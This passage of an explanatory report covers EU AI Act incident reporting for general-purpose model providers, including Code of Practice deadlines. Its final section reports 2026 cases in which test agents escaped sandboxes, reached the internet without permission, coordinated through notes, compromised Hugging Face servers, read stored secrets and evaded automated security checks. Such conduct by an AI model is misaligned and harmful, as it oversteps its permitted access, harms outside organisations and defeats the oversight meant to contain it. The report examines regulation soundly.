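# Reporting serious AI incidents to the EU AI Office, and the link to EU crisis response

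## The EU bodies involved when an AI model causes harm

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Among other things, it requires the companies behind the most capable AI models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission has had the power to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. The Act contains no emergency plan. Other legal texts set out the EU's emergency arrangements, and other institutions are mostly responsible for them. National governments run the police forces, hospitals and cyber teams that would carry out most of the response. If a powerful AI model causes serious harm in Europe, who learns of it, who can act, and who coordinates the governments concerned?

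Part of this system has already been used. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an American AI development platform. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).

### The Commission and its AI Office

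The Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws, and in a few fields, including competition and now the most general AI models, it also enforces them directly against companies. Article 88 of the Act (reproduced in RGPD's *Article 88*) gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules for companies that supply such models, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. A national regulator that suspects a breach can ask the Commission to act but cannot bring its own case.

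The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not a separate agency. *Article 3*, a page on the Commission's online service desk for the Act, defines the Office as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. A company that reports an incident to the Office is therefore reporting it to the institution that can later fine it. The Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), and a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises it. The panel can also send the Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, about a risky model.

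### National market surveillance authorities

Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale comply with EU law. Under the AI Act, they supervise AI *systems*, while the AI Office supervises *models*. A model is the trained component, such as one of OpenAI's GPT series. A system, such as ChatGPT, combines a model with an interface so that people can use it. AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, have no category of their own. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model and also count as a system. Both sets of rules can therefore apply to it.

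Amendments that took effect in July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved part of this work to the AI Office. The Office now has sole charge of most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, it supervises both ChatGPT and the underlying model. If a Portuguese software firm builds a customer-service tool on an OpenAI model, the Office supervises the model and a Portuguese authority supervises the tool. If OpenAI itself sold a system as a safety component for an electricity grid, the Office would still supervise the model, but a national authority would supervise the system, because the amended Article 75 excludes critical infrastructure from the transfer. There are also exceptions for border control, law enforcement, the courts and financial institutions. The Future of Life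 Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, reproduces the amended article in its online guide to the Act.

The grid case matters most here because damage to a power network is one of the likelier ways an AI failure could become a public emergency, and because different authorities would supervise the model and the system.

When a company reports a serious incident involving a high-risk system that the Office supervises, the Act requires the Office to promptly pass the relevant information to the market surveillance authority of the country where the company or its legal representative is situated. This may not be the country where the harm occurred. If an American company had its representative in Dublin, the Office would inform the Irish authority even if the victims were in Poland. A national authority that suspects an infringement involving one of these systems can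 also send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. That is a reasonable time for deciding whether to open a case, but too long to help anyone trying to stop an intrusion.

Some national authorities will work better than others. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission reminded member states that they still had to designate their authorities properly and give them adequate resources. The recitals in the official text of the July amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, list delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. A separate body, the European Data Protection Supervisor, supervises the AI systems that the EU's own institutions use.

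### The Council and its presidency

The Council of the EU brings together ministers from the 27 national governments. It runs the integrated political crisis response (IPCR), through which governments coordinate their political response to a major crisis, but it does not supervise AI companies. The Council presidency leads this coordination and passes to a different country every six months. Ireland holds it until the end of 2026, and Lithuania takes over on 1 January 2027.

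Governments also meet in the AI Board, a body of national representatives that advises on how to apply the Act but does not manage crises. It is easy to confuse with the Council, particularly since the Irish presidency chaired the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). At that meeting, the Board endorsed new rules under which it will elect a chair for two years, so in future the country that leads the Council in a crisis need not also chair the Board.

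### ENISA and the national cyber authorities

ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, supplies expertise and helps member states cooperate, but national cyber authorities and each country's incident response teams direct the response to an attack. These authorities and teams work together through EU networks under a plan called the Cyber Blueprint.

These authorities receive their own reports under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, which requires organisations such as hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers to notify their national authority or response team of significant cyber incidents. If an AI agent broke into a hospital network, the hospital would report the attack to its national cyber contacts, perhaps without knowing that an AI model was behind it. The company that made the model would report to the AI Office, perhaps without knowing how badly the hospital had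 been affected. Somebody would have to combine the two reports to connect the model to the harm at the hospital.

### What stays with the member states

No EU body can take over a member state's response to an emergency. The EU treaties leave national security solely to each state, and they let the EU support and coordinate national civil protection without replacing it. National governments decide whether to declare an emergency, send in the police or bring in the intelligence services.

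The AI Act preserves that line. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act's second article leaves national competences on national security untouched and excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A commercial chatbot is therefore still covered for its ordinary customers even if a defence ministry also uses it. Nor can governments draw the boundary wherever they please. A contribution on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, places the exclusion in a long history of member states claiming areas as their own and the EU's Court of Justice attaching conditions to those claims. In a real emergency the two sides would probably overlap, as an intelligence service might be investigating the same model that the AI Office was questioning the company about.

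### Which models and companies the rules cover

Whether the AI Office has any right to hear about an incident depends on four terms in the Act.

A **general-purpose AI model** is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. Examples include the models behind chatbots and coding agents. A program that only reads X-rays is not a general-purpose model, even if it reads them very well.

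The reporting duty covers only general-purpose models with **systemic risk**. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale to the products and services built on a model. The Commission's examples include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over an AI system. Because nobody can measure such a risk directly, the Act uses training compute as a proxy. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in this class, once its training has used a total of more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

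A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 of them a second would take 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to reach the threshold. A thousand such chips running continuously at that speed would take just under four months. The threshold creates only a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can amend the threshold as the technology changes.

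A model's class is set before any accident happens, and the severity of an accident does not change it. If a smaller model that the Commission had not designated contributed to a death, the systemic-risk rules would not require its maker to tell the AI Office. Other rules might require a report, depending on the product, but that report would not go to the AI Office.

The **provider** is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. Companies based outside the EU are covered too, and must normally appoint a representative inside it. A firm that adapts someone else's model does not usually become its provider. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's note on the Commission's guidance, it becomes one only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic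 risk, and its duties then cover only the modification.

**Placing on the market** means making a model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A provider can do this by offering the model as a download, through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software use the model), or as part of its own app. It is less certain whether the rules apply when a provider sells a model only outside Europe and another company builds it into a product for European customers. The Future of Life Institute argues that the Act's recitals support applying the rules in this case, but concedes that practice has yet to confirm it.

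This last term causes the most trouble for incident reporting. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a laboratory may test a model for months before then. OpenAI was still evaluating its models internally when they broke into Hugging Face.

### Reporting, enforcement and crisis response

Public discussion of AI incidents tends to merge three activities that have different purposes and, in the EU, different people in charge.

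An *incident report* gives information to a supervisor. Under the duty reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a provider must track and document serious incidents and report the relevant information, including possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. The provider must also inform national authorities "as appropriate". A report is not an admission that the provider broke the law, and it does not by itself start any effort to contain the harm.

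*Enforcement* means making a company comply, and the Commission can do this by demanding documents, evaluating a model, requiring changes, having a model withdrawn from the market and imposing fines. It can act without an incident, because a provider that neglects its risk assessments is in breach even if nothing goes wrong. A provider can also have a serious incident despite following every rule. The Commission's inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic this autumn were close to the line between enforcement and reporting. Uuk noted that they covered the number of incidents, where in the EU the effects were felt and what the companies had since changed. The answers could either complete the Office's understanding of the incidents or lead to an enforcement case.

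*Crisis response* limits the damage and keeps governments working together. It means isolating infected networks, restoring services, warning the public and agreeing on what ministers will do. It begins when the consequences are serious enough, whatever their cause, and cannot wait for anyone to establish fault. Enforcement can help to a limited extent, because ordering a provider to restrict a model might stop further harm, but it would not help a hospital whose records are already encrypted.

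Confusing these activities leads to misplaced complaints. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, told Soares that Europe's response had been "silence". That may be a fair criticism of crisis communication, but it is weak evidence about reporting. The Act makes what a provider tells the Office confidential, so the Office can be studying a report without the public knowing.

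The separation is also legal. Information that the Office gathers with its new investigative powers over AI systems may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. The provision leaves open whether those purposes include briefing a cyber crisis network during an attack.

### When the rules began to apply

The duties and the power to enforce them arrived a year apart:

- **1 August 2024:** the AI Act entered into force.
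- **2 August 2025:** the duties on model providers began to apply, incident reporting among them.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission's enforcement powers over those providers began.
- **2 August 2027:** providers of models released before August 2025 must comply by this date.

The gap exists because the Act's chapters took effect at different times. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* lists the chapter on general-purpose models among those that started in 2025, except for the article on fines for their providers. The chapter with the Commission's investigative powers is not on that early list, so it began on the Act's general start date in August 2026. OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face in the last weeks of the gap, when providers already had to report serious incidents but the Commission could not yet open a formal investigation or impose a fine.

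## What providers must report to the AI Office, and how fast

The AI Act covers incident reporting by model providers in a single clause, Article 55(1)(c). The clause sets no deadline in days and does not list what a report should contain. Most of that detail comes from the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and companies may choose to sign.

### The duty in Article 55

Providers must start on two parts of the duty, keeping track of serious incidents and documenting them, before there is anything to report. Most harm from a model will happen on other people's computers, so the provider needs a way to hear about it. It also needs to have kept the evidence in order to document an incident. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the part of the Code that covers systemic risk, includes the drafters' reasoning that by the time a provider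 learns of an incident, the information that would explain it is often scattered, and some of it may no longer exist. A provider that starts keeping logs only after hearing of an incident has therefore probably started too late.

Providers must report "without undue delay", which is open to interpretation. A provider might want two weeks to confirm that an attacker used its model, while the Commission might consider three days too long if the attack was still spreading. The report must cover "relevant information" about the incident and "possible corrective measures", so the provider has to propose fixes but need not have carried any out.

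The EU AI Act does not explain when it is "appropriate" to inform national competent authorities as well as the AI Office, or which country's authorities it means. *Recital 115*, one of the introductory paragraphs that give the reasons for the law, has providers reporting to both the Commission and national authorities, without that qualifier. This supports informing national authorities routinely, although a recital can only help to interpret a duty, not enlarge it.

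The AI Act defines a "national competent authority" as either a market surveillance authority or a notifying authority, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current Act. Notifying authorities approve the bodies that certify AI systems. Police forces, health ministries and cyber agencies don't qualify unless their government has given them one of these two roles. A provider could therefore notify every authority mentioned in Article 55 without telling anyone who would handle an emergency.

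### What counts as a serious incident

A serious incident, under Article 3(49), is an event involving an AI system, or a failure of one, that causes at least one of four harms, whether directly or indirectly:

- somebody's death, or serious damage to their health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, if it is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of duties in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
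- serious harm to property or the environment.

The threshold for a serious incident varies with the type of harm. A disruption of critical infrastructure must be irreversible as well as serious, so a six-hour blackout might not count unless somebody died or it caused serious damage. An infringement of fundamental-rights obligations does not have to be serious. Read literally, the definition would cover a recruitment tool that unlawfully rejected one applicant because of her sex. The definition sets no monetary threshold for serious harm to property. In September 2026, the news site Euractiv observed in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the reporting duty applies.

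The list is also narrower than the idea of systemic risk, which decides whether a model falls under the duty. Systemic risks include effects on public security and on society as a whole, but Article 3(49) has no equivalent category. If a model escaped its developer's control and somebody shut it down before it hurt anyone, that would not be a serious incident, even though loss of control is one of the risks the rules exist to prevent. Large-scale manipulation before an election would count only if it infringed an obligation protecting fundamental rights or caused another harm on the list.

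Another difficulty is that the definition of a serious incident concerns AI *systems*, while the duty to report falls on providers of *models*. The most literal reading, that a model on its own cannot have a serious incident, is weak because it would leave Article 55(1)(c) with almost no effect. A model also has to run inside software before it can affect anything, and the Act's definition of a system is broad enough to cover much of that software. Recital 115 also counts against the literal reading, since it refers to the "development or use of the model" causing a serious incident. The word "development" is itself a problem, however, because the research exemption in Article 2(8) takes much development work outside the Act.

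### How providers are supposed to find out

Commitment 9 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter details this duty. Signatories agree to set up processes for tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life. They also agree to provide enough staff and money for this work, based on the severity of the incident and the degree of their model's involvement.

A provider's own logs may show a user asking its model for help with malware, but not that the malware later infected a hospital. The Code therefore combines the provider's own monitoring with outside information. Signatories agree to consider methods such as collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, paying people who find flaws, keeping privacy-preserving logs, and checking known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model. Signatories that sell their own systems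 built on the model, such as a chatbot, must monitor the model there too.

Providers also agree to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must tell users and the companies that build on their model about any direct channels for reporting an incident to the provider or the authorities.

All this should work reasonably well for a model that runs on the provider's own servers. If anyone can download the model, the provider has no logs of how people use it. It will probably hear about an attack from a victim, a journalist or the police, and may struggle to tell whether the attacker used its model or somebody else's.

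### The nine items of information

A complete report under the Code covers nine items, each to the best of the provider's knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended, or the best available estimate;
2. the harm, and the person or group that suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. a description of the material showing the model's involvement;
6. what the provider has done, or intends to do, in response;
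7. what the provider recommends that the AI Office and national authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed or that somebody got around;
9. any patterns from post-release monitoring that probably have a connection to the incident, such as data on near misses.

Only the first seven items belong in the initial report. If the provider does not yet have some of the information, it can report anyway and record what is missing. It can redact details where other EU law requires this. The level of detail should match the severity of the incident.

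The seventh item is the only one in which a provider recommends action by the authorities. If a provider thought that electricity companies should disconnect a certain tool at once, it could say so here. But the recommendation would go to AI supervisors, who do not run electricity networks. None of the nine items expressly covers which countries the incident has reached or whether the provider has warned a cyber response team. The AI Office would need to know both to judge whether to involve anyone else.

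### The deadlines

The Code turns "without undue delay" into four time limits for the initial report.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within | Listed as a harm in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights | 5 days | No |
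| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Yes |

The deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the harm. Suppose an attacker shuts down a water company's control systems on 1 February, and investigators find traces of a particular model on 10 March and tell its provider the same day. The report is due by 12 March, so the provider can meet its deadline even if the Office first hears from it almost six weeks after the attack. A provider does not need proof before it reports, because a reasonably likely causal link is enough. It might still be tempted not to look very hard for incidents. The main safeguard against that is the duty to keep track of them, but it is much harder to check whether a provider has fulfilled that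 duty than whether it has missed a deadline.

The deadlines reflect urgency more than severity. Providers have two days to report a power grid disruption and ten to report a death. When one event causes several kinds of harm, the first report is effectively due by the shortest applicable deadline. The Code allows exceptions to all four deadlines "in exceptional circumstances" but gives no examples.

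These deadlines are fairly demanding if the aim is to help a supervisor understand what went wrong, but five days is a long time when someone is trying to contain a cyberattack. Attacked organisations have shorter deadlines of their own under NIS2, and the emergency services should learn of an attack from another source before the provider reports it to the AI Office.

After the initial report, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It must then send a final report covering all nine items within 60 days of resolution. The provider must keep its documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. Under the Code, signatories that are small or medium-sized companies can be exempt from some reporting commitments.

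### One breach from first report to last

Suppose that a signatory learns on 1 March 2027 that criminals used its model to break into a logistics company and copy its customers' personal data. This is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the five-day limit applies:

- **1 March:** the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement.
- **6 March:** the initial report is due, with the first seven items.
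- **3 April, 1 May and 29 May:** updates are due while the incident remains unresolved.
- **1 June:** the provider resolves the incident.
- **31 July:** the final report is due, with all nine items.

These are the latest permitted dates. If the provider filed its initial report on 4 March, the updates would be due by 1 April, 29 April and 27 May, because the four weeks run from that report. The provider would have to keep a document dated 31 July 2027 until at least 31 July 2032.

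The Office might not receive a full root cause analysis until 31 July, 152 days after the provider learned of its model's role. The provider should include parts of the analysis in its updates as they become available, but the Code sets no earlier deadline for the full analysis.

Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the signatory has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The definition does not require the AI Office to agree, so the provider would presumably make the first judgement itself. If it declared the incident resolved on 1 June, the four-weekly updates would end.

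The Code also lets a provider add similar incidents to its reports on the first one. If the same criminals used the same method against a second company on 20 March, the provider could apparently wait to report that attack until the update due on 3 April. This saves paperwork, but the Office would learn late that the attacks were spreading. The rule works better for many small harms of the same kind than for an attack in progress.

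### Cybersecurity breaches and near misses

The breach in this example would probably count as a serious incident under the Act as well as the Code, because copying customers' data may well infringe data-protection obligations, which protect a fundamental right. Other breaches are harder to classify, because the Code sets a reporting deadline for a "serious cybersecurity breach" but Article 3(49) does not list one among its harms.

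Signatories of the Code have five days to report "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that anyone needs in order to run it. The term covers access to the weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. A thief who copied the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities would have created a serious risk, but perhaps without yet injuring anyone, disrupting infrastructure or infringing a fundamental right. The developer could argue that it had suffered serious harm to its property, but it is not obvious that the definition of a serious incident covers this.

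The Code can be read narrowly, as only setting the speed for reporting breaches that also cause one of the Act's four harms. The Code's glossary supports this reading, because under it the Act's definition of a term prevails over any competing interpretation. The Code can also be read more widely, as an agreement by signatories to report serious breaches whether or not they cause one of those harms. Two points support the wider reading. The drafters specifically named exfiltration, which may cause none of the four harms at the time, and the Code should be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

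The narrow reading is probably right about the legal duty, since a voluntary code cannot widen a definition in an EU regulation. But a signatory that did not report stolen weights would struggle to persuade the AI Office that it was following the Code. It would be safer if the Commission confirmed that signatories should report these cases.

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories do not have to report a near miss on its own. They report near misses only under the ninth item of an incident report, as part of a pattern likely connected to an incident that did happen.

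The Code still requires signatories to take near misses into account when they identify a model's systemic risks. A near miss that suggests those risks are no longer acceptable should also lead a signatory to reassess its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages them. If it then changes the framework, it must give the AI Office the new version and explain the changes within five business days of confirming them. The Office could learn something about a near miss this way, but probably weeks or months later. If a new kind of attack failed by luck, the Office might receive no useful information about it before a second attack of the same kind.

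### The reporting template

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Its fields follow the information required by Commitment 9, and providers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c). The Commission said it wanted reporting to be consistent and transparent (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025).

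The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, pointed out that the form appears to lack a clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, even though providers have to send all three. An official who received several forms about the same incident could work out which was which from the dates and contents, but should not have to.

Under both the Code and the Commission's statements, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this with the rules on personal data breaches, under which a notification does not automatically lead to a penalty, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

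The caution seems justified. Stating that a report is not an admission does not stop the Commission from using the facts in it. The root cause analysis has to describe any safeguards that failed, which an investigator would want to know in a case about inadequate risk management. A provider's lawyers may therefore prefer a short, careful report to a frank one. But a provider that stays silent risks the Office hearing about the incident from someone else, and would then have to explain both the incident and the missing report.

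### Who has signed, and what binds the rest

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Meta had refused, claiming that the Code restricts innovation.

By September 2026, the list was slightly shorter and no longer included Accexible, which had been on it in April. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* then named 21 full signatories, including Anthropic and the five companies above. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers incident reporting. Meta was still absent, as were the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

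The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much of the risk the Code covers, because many of them are small or specialised firms that may never make a model with systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these rules. They also warned that the computing threshold could soon bring in hundreds of models unless the Commission updated it. For incident reporting, whether OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta have signed matters much more than whether the total is 21 or 26.

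Article 55(1)(c) also applies to companies that have not signed the Code. If Meta provides a model with systemic risk in the EU, it has the same duty as OpenAI. Meta has not committed to the Code's five-day limit, four-weekly updates or nine items. Under Article 55(2), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, it must instead show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". A harmonised standard, a technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request, would offer another route once one exists.

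The Code will probably influence how the Commission treats all providers, including those that have not signed it. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to comply, so a non-signatory that took a month to report a serious cyberattack would have to explain why five days was unreasonable. It could still make that case, for example by showing that it gave the Office better information than a hurried first report would have contained. A non-signatory can also sign later, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that there is no deadline.

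The Code is voluntary, as act legal notes even while describing Commitment 9 as a set of "binding obligations". A signatory that reports on the sixth day has missed a deadline in the Code but has not necessarily breached the Act. To establish a breach, the Commission would still have to show that the delay was undue. The missed deadline would be good evidence of that, and probably hard to rebut in most cases.

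### The separate duty for high-risk systems

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires a different group, providers of high-risk AI systems, to report serious incidents. These systems include ones that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help keep an electricity supply safe. The definition of a serious incident is the same, but the reports normally go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred.

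The outer limits are similar to the Code's, at two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for most other cases. The two-day limit also covers widespread infringements of laws that protect individuals, and there is no separate five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches. The clock is stricter than the Code's, because it starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, even if the provider has not yet learned that its product played a part. In some cases it can start when the *deployer*, the organisation using the system, becomes aware.

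Article 73 also requires more than Article 55 after a report arrives. The provider must investigate without delay, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The market surveillance authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. National authorities must also notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. Article 55 does not similarly require the AI Office to inform every government when a model provider reports an incident.

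For AI in medical devices, and for certain providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. If an AI diagnostic device contributed to a patient's death, the provider would therefore normally report it under the medical device rules.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that reports on the high-risk systems the AI Office supervises go to the Office rather than to a national authority. One company could therefore have to send the Office two reports about the same event, with deadlines that might run from different days. If OpenAI sold a recruitment system built on its own model and the system unlawfully discriminated against applicants, OpenAI could have to report under Article 55 as the model's provider and under Article 73 as the system's provider.

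The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September, with a separate template for high-risk systems, and invited comments until 7 November. The Commission promised clearer definitions, practical examples and an explanation of how the duty relates to other reporting rules in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025). Model providers would benefit from the same help, but the draft guidance explicitly does not cover Article 55(1)(c) (European Commission, 2025). They can still learn from how it interprets the shared definition, though its examples concern a different kind of product.

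Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the amended Act does not expressly postpone it. For now it has little or no practical effect, because it covers providers of high-risk systems and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start later. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. According to Orrick, recruitment, credit-scoring and similar systems already on the market by December 2027 will come under the high-risk requirements only if their providers substantially modify them afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

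## The OpenAI and Anthropic test breaches of 2026, and the research exemption

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies have signed the Code of Practice, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But the breaches happened during internal tests, and the AI Act exempts most testing before a model reaches the market. Lawyers still disagree about whether either company had to notify the AI Office.

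### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, inside a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no internet access. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards because the evaluation cannot measure the abilities of a model that refuses to attack. OpenAI had not planned to test anything on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. It published a detailed account of what went wrong in a technical report on 26 August.

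The problems began in May, when an agent in a training run could not access some files it needed and tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet. Other agents then started leaving notes for one another on an internal service, asking for material they lacked. By 26 May some agents had got onto the internet without permission, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed around then.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents used the internal service so heavily that it crashed. When staff investigated the next day, they found signs of an administrator-level compromise and took the service offline. OpenAI tightened its controls, told the software's maker about the flaw and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July agents again had access to the internet.

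Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counted the May and June episodes among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It adds that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not see how significant the agents' communication was. This affects reporting as well as security, because a company will not report something its leaders have not understood.

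None of these episodes clearly required a report. As far as OpenAI then knew, the agents had harmed nobody outside the company, so the May and June episodes look like near misses, and signatories do not have to report a near miss alone. The discovery of 5 July is a harder case. OpenAI had found a serious compromise of its own infrastructure during tests of its own models, which could count as a serious cybersecurity breach on a wide reading of the Code. If so, a report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. A report might not have prevented anything, since the Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers and OpenAI had already resumed testing, presumably because it thought the problem was under control.

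### The intrusion, and how OpenAI learned of it

The agents searched Hugging Face for solutions to their test tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of its production infrastructure, the live computers behind its service. They ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also obtained credentials for other parts of the company's systems and copied some private data.

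Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as an ordinary customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a separate alert led OpenAI to investigate activity inside its own network, where agents had read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios. By 20 July OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

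Two models took part. The main driver was an internal research model that OpenAI had never placed on the market and that only a few of its staff used. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, had a smaller role. One GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and another copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. These agents ran without the safeguards that apply to paying customers.

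OpenAI called the research model "prerelease" in its July announcement, which Common Dreams quoted, but in its August report it called the model a prototype that was not intended for release. Both descriptions fit a model that was not on the market in July, but "prerelease" suggests that OpenAI planned to release it, and this difference matters for the Code.

OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. An independent assessment by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported both findings. A supervisor would hope to find such information in a root cause analysis,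 and it became public more than five weeks after OpenAI's first announcement.

### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. On 30 July it reported that three Claude models had got into the real systems of three outside organisations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's monthly *AI Briefing* (2026).

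The cause was more ordinary than at OpenAI. A setup error had given the models live internet access, although their instructions said they were in a closed simulation. Anthropic described the techniques the models used as basic. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence of hacking skill than the Hugging Face breach, but they are hardly reassuring about the testing. A company that runs so many tests has to expect rare mistakes, and here the mistakes affected three organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

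Anthropic found the breaches by reviewing old test logs. Without that review, the Code's deadline might never have started. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how many old test logs a provider should search, or how often.

### When the companies told the AI Office

ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission "bilaterally" before the incidents became public. The official gave no dates for these notifications.

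According to OpenAI's chronology, the company found evidence of its models' involvement on 20 July and went public on 21 July, so it must have told the Commission on one of those two days. The Code's five-day deadline would have been 25 July. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) notes that OpenAI said it became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face disclosed the incident. Even if the five days had started with that disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI would have met the deadline. It would have been late only if the five days had started on 5 July, when it discovered the compromise.

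Anthropic's timing is less certain. It began its review after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July and published the results on 30 July, so no more than nine days passed between finding a breach and telling the Commission. Anthropic met the deadline if it found the first breach on 25 July or later, but it was two days late if, for example, it found one on 22 July and told the Commission on 29 July.

These contacts may not have been reports in the legal sense. A phone call or short briefing could be prompt but lack the seven items that the Code requires in an initial report. The official said that the companies would send more information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that by October the AI Office had judged the documents both companies provided voluntarily to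 be insufficient and had sent formal requests for information.

The word "voluntarily" may be a journalist's choice. If it reflects the companies' own position, they could say that they informed the Office as a courtesy and never accepted that the law required it. OpenAI informed the Office quickly, and Anthropic did so at least fairly quickly, but that does not settle whether they had a duty to report or whether they fulfilled it.

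### Whether the breach was a serious incident

The first question, before the research exemption, is whether the intrusion caused a harm listed in Article 3(49). It was clearly a serious cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense, but it does not fit easily under any of the article's four harms.

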